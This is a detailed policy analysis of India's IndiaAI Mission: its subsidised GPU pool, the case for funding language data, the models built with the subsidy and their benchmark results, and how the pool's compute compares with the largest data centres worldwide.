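Sahdev proposes paying consenting speakers to record languages that have little written text, and keeping the recordings publicly owned. He also wants to digitise court records, university theses and the tapes of All India Radio, the state broadcaster. He doesn't want to end the GPU subsidy, and accepts that "a startup that cannot afford a GPU cannot begin."

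His first premise is true of a fixed task but not of the price of hardware. Business Standard's *AI is getting cheaper to run* (2026) reported in August that models were getting cheaper to run, but that demand for data centres, computing and electricity was pushing up the cost of infrastructure, including in India. Within the pool, the average L1 price was almost the same in October 2026 as in February 2025. A start-up that waited those 20 months could have built a better model with the same number of GPU hours, but its competitors could have done the same.

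The providers own the GPUs and bear the loss as they age, so Sahdev's second premise, that India is "buying a perishable good", misdescribes what the state buys. If rents fall, the Mission's 40 per cent share can fall too, but only when a new tender brings a lower L1 price. His objection is stronger against the planned five-year purchase, which could commit the state to paying for hardware that is out of date well before the contract ends.

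Sahdev's third premise is the strongest, although some of his three reasons for it are better than others. Someone who has died can't be recorded later, however large the budget. Machine-written text is a serious problem for collecting data from the web, but it doesn't affect court archives or old radio tapes, which will still be there in five years if someone stores them properly. Sahdev also doesn't estimate how much Indian-language text is missing or what it would cost to collect, so it is hard to judge how much money the work could use.

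### Does data get only 2 per cent?

Sahdev takes the comparison of budget shares from Bharath Reddy, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution. According to the institution's note, compute takes more than 40 per cent of the Mission's outlay and the other pillars "seem to not be getting much attention in terms of funding". The share is correct, but the remark about the other pillars is an inference, because the government has not published spending by pillar. The note does not go as far as Sahdev does, and suggests that the compute subsidy also creates demand for Indian data centres.

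The 2 per cent figure understates government spending on data. According to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, the foundation models pillar had its own target for 2025-26 of gathering and labelling data in 12 languages. Outside the Mission, MeitY funds a national language technology programme from its general research budget, and the government has a translation service, Bhashini. Sahdev notes that Bhashini reportedly handled about 2.5 billion requests in 2026. He would like to preserve them as a record of how Indians use their languages, but acknowledges that this would first require rules on consent, because people who ask for a translation have not agreed to donate their words.

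The datasets pillar has produced a good deal on a small budget. Its library, AIKosh, grew from about 3,000 datasets in July 2025 to 7,541 in February 2026. However, it mostly gathers existing data, and the number of datasets is a poor measure of their quality, just as the number of GPUs is a poor measure of computing power. Collecting government spreadsheets does not help preserve a language that few people write. The recording work that Sahdev wants would need a new programme as well as more money.

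### The case for compute

The government argues that Indian start-ups and universities had ideas and skills but could not afford GPUs. NeGD added in a March 2026 release that demand for GPUs has grown as data centres and cloud services have spread.

The evidence that compute was the right thing to fund was mixed from the start. Two months after the Cabinet approved the Mission, Amlan Mohanty of Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, summarised discussions among officials, founders and researchers in *Compute for India* (2024). Academics said clearly that they needed dedicated computing for research. Start-ups' need was less certain, because global cloud companies were meeting current demand and most start-ups seemed to be running models rather than training them. Some participants doubted that there would be enough customers for new GPUs, and some warned that the chips could be obsolete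 in a few years. Mohanty recommended a separate cluster for universities and more attention to data and skills.

Later events have supported the doubts about start-ups. Four-fifths of the pool was idle a year after the portal opened, despite a large discount, which suggests that price was not the main obstacle for most of them. Universities' need for compute is harder to judge. Academics and researchers had only 31 of the 190 approved projects by March 2026, but the eligibility rules exclude some of them and the Mission has not built them a cluster of their own. The low number may reflect the rules more than a lack of need.

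The argument is stronger for teams that build large models. The Mission received more than 500 proposals for foundation models and chose 12 in its first two phases, according to the Press Information Bureau. The free compute probably attracted some applicants who had little chance of building anything useful. Still, few Indian start-ups could have paid a bill as large as Sarvam's, and a contest for a small number of such grants is a reasonable use of public money.

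Start-ups that get free GPUs still need money to pay engineers. *AI mission startups face funding gap*, published by telecomlive, reports that Sarvam recently raised $234 million but most other start-ups in the programme have raised only a fraction of that. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that Indian AI builders were getting funding but had trouble obtaining chips, memory and power. The two reports describe different groups. Established companies with customers can raise money but need hardware. Many of the Mission's model builders already have a grant for hardware and are short of money for other expenses. For them, the slow start of the ₹1,942.5 crore startup pillar may matter more than the balance between compute and data.

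### Could the Mission fund both?

Moving 5 per cent of the compute outlay, or ₹228 crore, to datasets would more than double the datasets budget. In the Mission's first two years, this would probably not have affected GPU users, since most of the compute money was unspent. But the Mission lacked programmes that were ready to spend, and a larger allocation for data would not have fixed that by itself.

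The choice may become harder in 2026-27. Even if IndiaAI received its full ₹800 crore for 2025-26 and spent everything it had on GPUs, about ₹500 crore of the subsidies granted by May would still have been unpaid when the new financial year began. If teams use all their hours, those bills could take half or more of this year's ₹1,000 crore budget. Sahdev warns that when money is short, the largest programme keeps its funding and slower work gets postponed. A recording project with no contracts yet would be much easier to delay than a GPU bill already due.

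## What has been built with the GPUs?

The clearest result of the subsidised GPUs is a pair of language models from Sarvam, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which anyone can download and use. They do well at maths, and the larger one is good at chatting in Indian languages, but Google's free Gemma 4 models beat them on most independent tests. Other teams in the programme have launched a 17-billion-parameter language model, speech models and a video generator, though it is harder to tell how much those relied on the pool's GPUs.

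### How the government chose the teams

The Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) lists the 12 teams that IndiaAI had chosen by February 2026 from more than 500 proposals: Sarvam, Soket, Gnani, Gan, Avataar, ZenteiQ, GenLoop, IntelliHealth, Shodh AI, Fractal Analytics, Tech Mahindra Maker's Lab and BharatGen. It calls them all start-ups, although the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay leads BharatGen, and Tech Mahindra is one of India's largest IT companies. The call for proposals favoured models trained on Indian data and suited to the country's languages and society, according to Agarwal and Jain's *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026).

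By August 2026 the number of selected proposals had risen to 20, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. Twelve were for "large multimodal models", which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight were for small language models. The "multimodal" label seems loose, because Sarvam's two main models only read and write text.

Applicants keep the intellectual property in what they build, so the public can use a model only on the terms its developer chooses, even if the Mission paid for all the computing.

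The table compares the planned model sizes that the first four teams announced, as reported in *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, with what the teams have launched.

| Team | Plan in 2025 | Launched |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | 70 billion parameters, with reasoning and voice | Text models of 30 and 105 billion, with separate speech models |
| Soket | 120 billion | None listed by Agarwal and Jain |
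| Gan | 70 billion | None listed by Agarwal and Jain |
| Gnani | 14 billion, with voice | A 5-billion voice model, as a preview |

Agarwal and Jain surveyed the 12 teams in August 2026 and could name models from only six. Their list leaves out Gnani's voice model, so it may have missed others. Only Sarvam had published test results across several kinds of task.

### Inside the models

Sarvam and BharatGen both use a "mixture of experts" design. Part of the model consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and the model picks a few of them for each token. BharatGen's Param2, for example, has 64 experts and uses six for each token, plus two that are always on. Such a model needs enough memory for all its parameters, but the computation for each token depends only on the "active" ones. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model does far less computation per token than a conventional model with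 70 billion parameters, the size Sarvam first planned.

The main sources for the next table are Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, BharatGen's *Param2-17B-A2.4B-Thinking* and, for Gnani's model, Voice&Data's *Gnani.ai unveils Inya VoiceOS under India AI Mission*.

| | Sarvam 105B | Sarvam 30B | Param2 | Inya VoiceOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 106 billion | 32 billion | 17 billion | 5 billion |
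| Active parameters | 10.3 billion | 2.4 billion | 2.4 billion | Not given |
| Training data | 12 trillion tokens | 16 trillion tokens | 22 trillion tokens | 14 million hours of speech, 8 trillion text tokens |
| Indian languages | 22 | 22 | 22 | More than 15 |
| Longest input | 128,000 tokens | 65,000 tokens | 4,096 tokens | Not given |
| GPUs | H100s from the pool | H100s from the pool | H100s, probably 512 | Not given |
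| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Non-commercial | Not given |
| Launch | February 2026 | February 2026 | February 2026 | February 2026 |

All four appeared around the India AI Impact Summit. Sarvam put its weights (the trained parameters) online in early March, on 6 March according to ApX's *Sarvam-105B*.

Sarvam trained its models from scratch in three phases, the last on long documents. It then fine-tuned them on selected examples and used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for answers that pass a program's check or meet a marking scheme. Sarvam used other models to generate much of the training text. The company reports that a "substantial portion" of the training went to the ten most-spoken Indian languages but gives no percentage.

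BharatGen disclosed more about its training data. English makes up half of Param2's training tokens, code 19 per cent and text in Indian languages 16 per cent. Although Param2 was built for Indian languages, it learned mostly from English and code, partly because much less text exists in Indian languages.

Gnani's Inya VoiceOS takes in speech and produces speech directly. Most voice assistants turn speech into text, generate a written reply and then read it aloud, which adds delay and loses the speaker's tone. Gnani reports that its model responds in under a second and can handle interruptions from callers. The company called the release a research preview ahead of a planned 14-billion-parameter model.

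The licences matter to the start-ups the Mission wants to help. Apache 2.0 lets a company build a product on Sarvam's models without asking or paying. Param2's licence on AIKosh, the government's library, forbids commercial use (BharatGen, *Param2-17B-Thinking*, 2026). Yet the launch announcement in Analytics Insight's *BharatGen Unveils 17B Parameter Sovereign Multilingual AI Model* invited enterprises to start deploying the model immediately. About seven months after Param2 went up on AIKosh, the site had recorded only 94 downloads, though developers can also get the model from Hugging Face, which is much more popular.

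### How much computing did they take?

The rule of thumb from earlier, six operations per parameter per token, also works for these models if it counts only active parameters:

Sarvam 105B: 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion = 7.4 × 10²³ operations

Sarvam 30B: 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion = 2.3 × 10²³ operations

If each H100 performed 400 trillion operations a second, the two final runs would need about 675,000 GPU-hours. That is less than 4 per cent of the 17.9 million GPU-hours in Sarvam's grant, or about a week on all 4,096 GPUs. Mixture-of-experts models usually run less efficiently, but even at half that speed the runs would use about 8 per cent of the grant.

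Some of the remaining GPU hours must have gone on test runs, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic text, all of which can use a lot of computing. Sarvam also built speech and document-reading models. It doesn't appear to have published how it divided the hours, or how many of the GPUs were idle at any time. The estimate suggests that Sarvam could have trained considerably larger models within the same grant if it had had the data and a working method from the start.

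Param2 was a much smaller job. BharatGen reports 24 days of training on H100s and an energy use of 258,048 kilowatt-hours, calculated from the chips' rated power plus 25 per cent for the data centre. At the usual rating of 700 watts, that comes to exactly 512 GPUs and about 295,000 GPU-hours, a sixtieth of Sarvam's grant. BharatGen's *Param 1* reports that its earlier model was also trained on 512 H100s.

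At the pool's on-demand price, that much GPU time would cost ₹4.5 crore, less than 0.5% of BharatGen's ₹989 crore award. Most of the award must therefore be for other work, presumably including larger models, so Param2 is a poor guide to what the award will eventually fund.

### The developers' own tests

Sarvam compared its 105B model with three open models of roughly similar total size: GLM-4.5-Air from China's Zhipu, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. The 105B scored 98.6 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 90.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It beat GLM-4.5-Air on every test except SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes real software bugs. On that test it scored 45.0 to GLM-4.5-Air's 57.6.

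These results are less impressive than they look. Agarwal and Jain point out that leading developers no longer report MMLU or MATH-500, because most good models now score near the top. On harder tests, the 105B was well behind the best models of August 2026. It scored 78.7 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agarwal and Jain also give it 11.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, against 64.7 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. This comparison probably overstates the gap, because Claude was allowed to use tools such as web search, and Sarvam doesn't mention tools for its own score.

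Sarvam's most convincing test of its 105B model used a January 2026 paper from JEE Main, India's national engineering entrance exam. The questions could not have been in the model's training data, which ended in June 2025. The model got 70 of 75 questions right on its first attempt, including all 25 in mathematics. It can't read diagrams, so a Google model first described them in words.

Sarvam designed its own test for Indian languages. It translated 110 English prompts into 22 languages, using both the native script and the Latin letters many people use for messaging. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers on fluency, correct language and script, usefulness, and length. The 105B model won 90 per cent of these comparisons on average and the 30B model 89 per cent. But only one of the four measures, usefulness, covers whether an answer is right, so a model could win most comparisons on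 style while getting many facts wrong.

BharatGen's figures for Param2 need even more care, because BharatGen switched off step-by-step reasoning in every model it tested, which severely handicaps some of them. It gives OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B 24 per cent on HumanEval, a coding test on which Sarvam gives the same model 96. Under these conditions, Param2 scored 59 on MMLU in Hindi, compared with 50 for GPT-OSS-20B. In English, it scored 58, behind even an older Alibaba model with similar active parameters. Param2 probably does have an advantage in Hindi over models that answer without reasoning, but BharatGen's results don't show how it compares with rivals at their best.

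### Independent tests

Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives results from a firm that runs the same tests on models from many companies. In April it scored the 105B at 18 on its general index and the 30B at 12. Both were far ahead of Sarvam's previous model, at 8, but behind open models of similar total size:

| Around 100 billion parameters | Score | Around 30 billion parameters | Score |
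|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33 | GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | Qwen3 30B | 22 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 | Qwen3 32B | 17 |
| Sarvam 105B | 18 | Sarvam 30B | 12 |

GLM-4.5-Air scored five points higher than Sarvam's 105B model on this index, although it had lost to the 105B on nearly all the tests Sarvam chose. One reason is that the index includes harder practical tasks. On a test of programming in a computer terminal, the 105B completed 1.5 per cent of the tasks and GLM-4.5-Air completed 20.5 per cent. Both Sarvam models also did badly on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, because they tended to guess when they should have declined to answer.

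The 105B did better at some office-style tasks that require using tools, beating GLM-4.5-Air. It also has slightly fewer active parameters, so it needs a little less computing for each token. But GPT-OSS-120B activates only about 5 billion parameters, half as many as the 105B, and scored far higher on the general index. A company paying its own GPU bill would therefore need a particular reason, such as Indian languages, to choose Sarvam's model.

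### Are the models better in Indian languages?

The best independent evidence comes from *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat. They translated standard tests into Indian languages, added existing Indian tests and ran ten open models on them. They tested a later version of the 105B, apparently an update from October. Google's Gemma 4 comes in two versions, one with 31 billion parameters and one with 26 billion, of which about 4 billion are active.

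| Test in Indian languages | Sarvam 105B | Sarvam 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 96.5 | 95.5 | 97.8 | 97.3 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 72.5 | 59.7 | 84.4 | 79.8 |
| Indian exam questions (MILU) | 84.4 | 74.7 | 87.6 | 85.6 |
| Facts about India (IndicQuest) | 51.2 | 36.6 | 61.8 | 57.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 82.9 | 45.5 | 85.0 | 83.3 |
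| Translation from English | 81.5 | 2.8 | 58.7 | 52.5 |
| Usefulness in chat (IndiVibe) | 83.0 | 63.1 | 77.6 | 72.1 |

The smaller Gemma beats Sarvam's 105B on five of these seven tests even though it has a quarter of the total parameters and fewer active ones, so efficiency can't explain Sarvam's lower scores.

Sarvam's 105B is strong at Indian-language writing, but how strong depends on the test. It leads on the translation test in the table, while both Gemma models are slightly ahead on two older ones. Its lead in chat comes from IndiVibe, which appears to be Sarvam's own test, since both use the same four measures. On another chat test, the judge gave the 105B 3.6 for language quality and both Gemmas 4.9.

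The 30B's translation score is so low that something may have gone wrong in the set-up, since the same model gives reasonable answers in chat. Some of the translated questions are also flawed. Native speakers reviewed only a fifth of the questions that had passed the automatic checks, and rejected 27 per cent of those they reviewed. Bad questions affect every model's score, so they make small differences between models less reliable than large ones.

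Knowledge of India is a clearer weakness. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 3,471 questions written from Indian textbooks and exam guides and translated into 19 languages. In English, Gemma 4 31B answered 62 per cent correctly and Sarvam 30B 49 per cent. In Hindi, Gemma scored 67 per cent, while Sarvam averaged about 39 across subjects. On Hindi questions about law, Gemma scored 62 per cent and Sarvam 28. Another Gemma model marked the answers, which might have favoured Gemma 4 31B, but simple text matching produced almost the same ranking.

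The larger Gemma uses about 13 times as many parameters per token as Sarvam 30B, so it should be able to store more knowledge, but this doesn't explain why Sarvam's score falls by ten points from English to Hindi. *IndicDBBench* (2026) shows a similar drop for Sarvam 105B on a different task, turning questions into database queries. The model succeeded 20 per cent of the time in English and 13 per cent on average in five Indian languages. OpenAI's smaller models lost about as many points, while an older Gemma lost far more.

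Most models split Indian words into many tokens, which makes text in Indian languages slower and more expensive to produce. Sarvam designed its models to need fewer tokens per word, a practical advantage that benchmarks don't measure. The gains are largest in languages such as Odia and Santali. Sarvam estimates that its 30B model can produce Indian-language text up to ten times as fast as a comparable Qwen model on the same hardware.

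On 22 November 2026, Sarvam released an upgraded version of the 105B, Sarvam-105B-1711, described by 葉 (2026) in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* ("India's Sarvam AI releases upgraded open-source model that runs on a single graphics card"). On Sarvam's own tests, its score in Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1, and its average on eight tests of customer-service-style conversation rose from 42.6 to 73.9. The company also cut the price by about two-thirds, to 15 cents per million tokens. The compressed version fits on one 96-gigabyte card, so a bank or a government office could run it without renting from the pool. According to Kanchwala, in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, Sarvam says it performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models and well below its best.

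### Applications

The Mission had selected 30 applications by March 2026 and has held 11 national hackathons and challenges. The August reply to parliament reported 62 prototypes and 20 AI tools in use at public institutions, but the press account of the reply doesn't name the tools or give their user numbers. A tool that sends questions to an existing model may need little or no GPU time from the pool, so the number of tools is weak evidence of what the subsidy achieved.

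Some of the model builders have large customers. Gnani told Padmanabhan (2026), in *Gnani.ai launches multilingual speech model Vachana STT as India pushes sovereign AI*, that its speech recognition system handles about 10 million calls a day. Sarvam uses its 30B model for its telephone agents and its 105B model for its chat assistant, Indus. The Press Information Bureau also describes a partnership between Sarvam and UIDAI, the agency behind India's Aadhaar identity numbers, to provide voice services and fraud alerts in ten languages on the agency's own computers. Agarwal and Jain work at UIDAI, so they have a connection to Sarvam, although their assessment of its models is not favourable. BharatGen is working with the state of Maharashtra on a government assistant called MahaGPT.

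### What would have existed anyway?

Sarvam's two models have the strongest link to the subsidy. The company says it did all their training on the Mission's compute, and Agarwal and Jain trace that compute to Yotta's H100s. Without the grant, Sarvam would probably still have built language models. It had already trained a small one from scratch and adapted its previous large model from one by the French company Mistral. At the pool's prices, the GPU time for the final runs might have cost only ₹9 crore to ₹19 crore, which a well-funded start-up could have paid. The months of experiments before those runs would have cost far more, so the grant probably made the models larger and let Sarvam release them sooner.

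Param2 is a less certain case. The Department of Science and Technology also funds BharatGen, which trained its earlier Param-1 on Yotta's cloud. Agarwal and Jain link Param2 to AIRAWAT, the government supercomputer outside the pool, but couldn't confirm where it was trained. Param2 needed only 512 GPUs for 24 days, so it could well have gone ahead with other public money.

Gnani had a similar product before the compute portal opened. In *Groundbreaking LLM for Speech Automation Supports 14 Languages* (October 2024), it announced a speech-to-speech model and said the model was trained on 14 million hours of speech, the same figure it later gave for Inya VoiceOS. The new model may well be better, but Gnani evidently had the data, GPUs and customers to build voice models without the Mission.

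Avataar's video generator, Varya, relied more on a Chinese company's model than on the pool. Agarwal and Jain report that Avataar "distilled" Varya from Alibaba's free Wan 2.2, meaning it trained Varya to imitate that model, and adapted it to Indian settings. Distillation normally takes much less computing than training from scratch. Subsidised GPUs may have made the work cheaper, but Avataar could probably have done it on a modest number of rented ones.

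## How large is the pool by world standards?

The pool has about as much computing power as 44,000 Nvidia H100s. That is 4 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2, the most powerful data centre in late 2026. But the pool is large, at least nominally, compared with other countries' public schemes for researchers and start-ups. Its chips together have enough computing power to train a model on the scale of most Claude models released in 2026, but they belong to many companies in several cities and cannot work as one machine.

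### Converting the pool to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing worldwide, measures data centres in H100-equivalents. Its *Methodology* divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. (The earlier figure of 989 trillion is for 16-bit numbers, which take twice as long.) A B200 performs 4,500 trillion, so it counts as 2.27 H100s.

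The numbers of chips below come from IndiaAI's current table, without the chips that Ishan and E2E added later.

| Chip | Number | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 8,192 | 2.27 | 18,600 |
| Nvidia H100 | 16,496 | 1.00 | 16,500 |
| Nvidia H200 | 5,868 | 1.00 | 5,900 |
| Google Trillium TPU | 1,050 | 0.93 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia L40S | 1,973 | 0.37 | 700 |
| Nvidia L4 | 1,608 | 0.12 | 200 |
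| All others | 3,044 | about 0.3 | 1,000 |
| Total | 38,231 | | about 44,000 |

The total could be a few thousand too high or too low. If every H100 were the slower PCIe version, it would fall to 40,000. If all the "others" were AMD's MI300X, it would rise to 47,000. The newer list of 45,081 chips comes to about 50,000 H100-equivalents.

Whether Yotta has installed its B200s matters far more, since they account for over two-fifths of the total. State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, which covers the period to 1 October 2026, cites a November 2025 US securities filing by Yotta's parent company, Nidar Infrastructure. According to the filing, all of Yotta's 8,192 H100s were running, and 8,192 B200s and 2,048 H200s were on order. The index found no confirmation that Yotta had installed either order. Without the B200s, the pool has about 25,000 H100-equivalents. The H100 count in the filing is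 also only about half of the 16,000 that Yotta had announced by late 2025.

### Next to the largest data centres

Colossus 2 led Epoch AI's ranking of data centers by electrical power in September 2026, at 946 megawatts. By 6 November, New Carlisle, an Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic, had overtaken it, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The computing figures in the next table come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *AI data centers updates*.

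| Site | Main users | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, United States | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, United States | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| IndiaAI pool, all sites | Approved Indian users | 44,000 | about 55 MW |

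New Carlisle uses the most power but ranks third in computing capacity, because Amazon's own chips do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newest ones. The pool's 55 megawatts is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. Epoch uses the same method when it knows which chips a site has.

Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Within that margin, the pool could be between 3 and 6 per cent of Colossus 2. Epoch's estimate for the site may be too low. It implies about 440,000 chips, but Elon Musk wrote in September that the site had 550,000, according to the State of AI Report.

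Huawei has about 112,000 of its own chips at Horinger, three times as many as the IndiaAI pool, but they provide less than twice the computing power.

The pool would have ranked much higher when the Mission began. In August 2024, when IndiaAI opened its first tender, the largest data centre had the computing power of 80,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Today's pool would have had more than half that. The record for a single data centre has since doubled about every seven months.

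Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 16 million H100s. The pool has less than 0.3 per cent of that, though it excludes the many chips in India that companies use privately. Some firms outside the technology industry also have large clusters. The State of AI Report lists 4,032 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at a Texas site owned by Jane Street, a trading firm. Their computing power equals that of about 10,000 H100s, more than approved users were running across the whole pool in early 2026.

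The gap in spending is just as wide. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, the Mission's five-year budget would last about ten days.

### Too small, or too large?

Abhishek Singh, who led IndiaAI while it assembled the pool, considered 40,000 GPUs too few. Raghav Chadha, a member of parliament, made the same complaint in February 2026. He told the Rajya Sabha that a shortage of GPUs, not of money or talent, was the main constraint on Indian AI, and that a pool of about 34,000 was very small by world standards, according to IANS's *GPU Shortage, Not Funds, Chokes India's AI Dreams* (2026). The official count had passed 38,000 by then, but the difference hardly affects his argument.

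Jitendra Singh, the science minister, accepted the concern in his reply. He pointed to the 40 per cent subsidy and said that teams building larger models, such as those with 30 or 65 billion parameters, were also getting access from "additional sources", which the report of the exchange does not identify.

Singh and Chadha called the pool too small, even though four-fifths of it was idle, because they were judging it by what a leading AI company uses. No approved Indian user comes close to that. Even the whole pool would be inadequate for a company that wanted to compete with OpenAI. More GPUs would therefore help only if India also had teams with the money, data and engineers to use thousands at once.

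### What could the chips train?

The number of operations a cluster can perform is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that speed they sustain, and the time in seconds. For the 4,096 H100s that Sarvam received, running for half a year at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak:

4,096 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 15.8 million seconds = 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is slightly more than outside estimates of the training behind GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023.

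The next table shows how long different sets of chips would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, roughly four times as many, under the same assumptions.

| Chips | Days to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| Sarvam's 4,096 H100s | 714 |
| Yotta's 8,192 H100s | 357 |
| All 12,896 H100s offered in the first tender round | 227 |
| Yotta's 8,192 B200s | 157 |
| The whole pool | 67 |
| Colossus 2 | under 3 |

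These times assume 40 per cent efficiency. At 30 per cent, each would be a third longer. Training with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes most leading developers now use, could cut the times by up to half, but keeping such a run stable takes skill.

The figure of 10²⁶ is useful because Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released during the year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than this (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Companies usually keep such numbers secret. The count includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish, who is, like Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

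In theory, the pool has enough chips to train a model on the scale of most recent Claudes. Yotta's B200s alone could do the computation in about five months if they are running on one network.

The word "most" still allows for Anthropic's largest models to have used more compute. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest lines, probably did, and considers a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. The 12,896 H100s would need nearly two years to reach that figure.

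An Indian team would also probably get a weaker model from the same number of operations. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute"). Leading companies publish few of those methods. The disclosure weakens Chadha's claim that GPUs are the primary constraint. Sarvam's 105B used less than 1 per cent of 10²⁶ operations in its final run, though its grant would have allowed far more. A good deal of the gap between it and the best Claude models must come from differences in methods, data and experience.

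### Why the chips don't add up to one cluster

No one could have used the 12,896 H100s from the first round together. Yotta had offered 8,192 of them, and the other 4,704 belonged to several smaller providers. Sarvam's GPUs are at Yotta's site in Navi Mumbai, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. Other providers' GPUs are as far away as Noida and Bengaluru, and NVIDIA reports that E2E is building a newer cluster in Chennai.

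Distance matters because the chips must exchange results at every step of training. Engineers usually give each group of chips different text, so each group computes its own corrections to the model's parameters. The chips must combine all these corrections before the next step can begin.

Sarvam's 105B model, for example, has 106 billion parameters, so one set of corrections takes up about 212 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If a step covers 16 million tokens, 4,096 H100s can finish the arithmetic in about 0.6 seconds. Sending 212 gigabytes from Mumbai to Hyderabad over a 100-gigabit line would take 17 seconds, so the chips would be idle more than 95 per cent of the time.

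Inside a good cluster, each GPU typically has its own network connection of around 400 gigabits a second, so thousands of links carry data at once. This network is a large part of what a customer pays for in a training cluster, but H100-equivalents do not measure it.

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that gets around this problem by having each site train its own copy of a model for hundreds of steps before the sites compare results. With one exchange every 500 steps, the same line would add only about 5 per cent to the training time. However, the sites would need similar hardware and matching software, and the model may come out slightly worse. Several competing providers would also have to reserve their chips for the same months and agree on who pays when one of them fails. The portal does not appear to offer a joint contract of this kind.

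Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are usually less than 10 kilometres apart, so the pool does not qualify. Even buildings that count as one site may not be on the same network, and several customers may share them. So Colossus 2's million H100-equivalents, like the pool's GPUs, do not all serve one training run, but its users can connect far more chips than anyone in India can.

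### Computing beyond the final run

The final training run is only a small part of developing a model. Performing 10²⁶ operations on H100s would take about 70 million GPU-hours. At the pool's on-demand price, that would cost ₹1,075 crore ($116 million), more than the Mission's whole budget for 2026-27.

Anthropic's computing bill is far larger, at $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Ten runs of 10²⁶ operations would cost only about an eighth of that at the Indian price, yet most of the money went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

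Much of the rest probably goes to experiments. Before a large run, a team trains many small models to find which data mixture, design and settings work best. These tests don't prevent every large run from failing, but they can catch mistakes that would be very expensive to discover after two months on thousands of chips.

Reinforcement learning can also need a lot of computing, and the gains can be large. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. A team that budgets only for the first stage would miss such gains.

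Then the model needs chips to answer its users. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Suppose 10 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day on Sarvam's 105B, counting both what the model reads and what it writes:

2 × 10.3 billion × 100 billion tokens = 2.1 × 10²¹ operations a day.

Over a year, that comes to 7.5 × 10²³ operations, about the same as the model's final training run. Chips usually work less efficiently when serving users than in training. At 10 per cent of peak speed, the service would need about 240 H100s on average, and more at busy times. India could easily find that many. But a service for several hundred million people, with a model ten times as large, could use the entire pool and leave nothing for training.

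### Public computing in other countries

The programme mainly serves start-ups, universities and government offices, so other governments' schemes for similar users are a fairer standard than leading AI companies.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in 2024. NAIRR gives researchers time on existing public supercomputers and on services that companies donate, so it has no fixed number of GPUs. The public machines can be small; DeltaAI in Illinois, for example, has 608 Nvidia GH200 chips, each equivalent to about one H100. The Department of Energy plans a much larger system, Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. It would be several times as powerful as the IndiaAI pool, but the State of AI Report lists it as still in planning.

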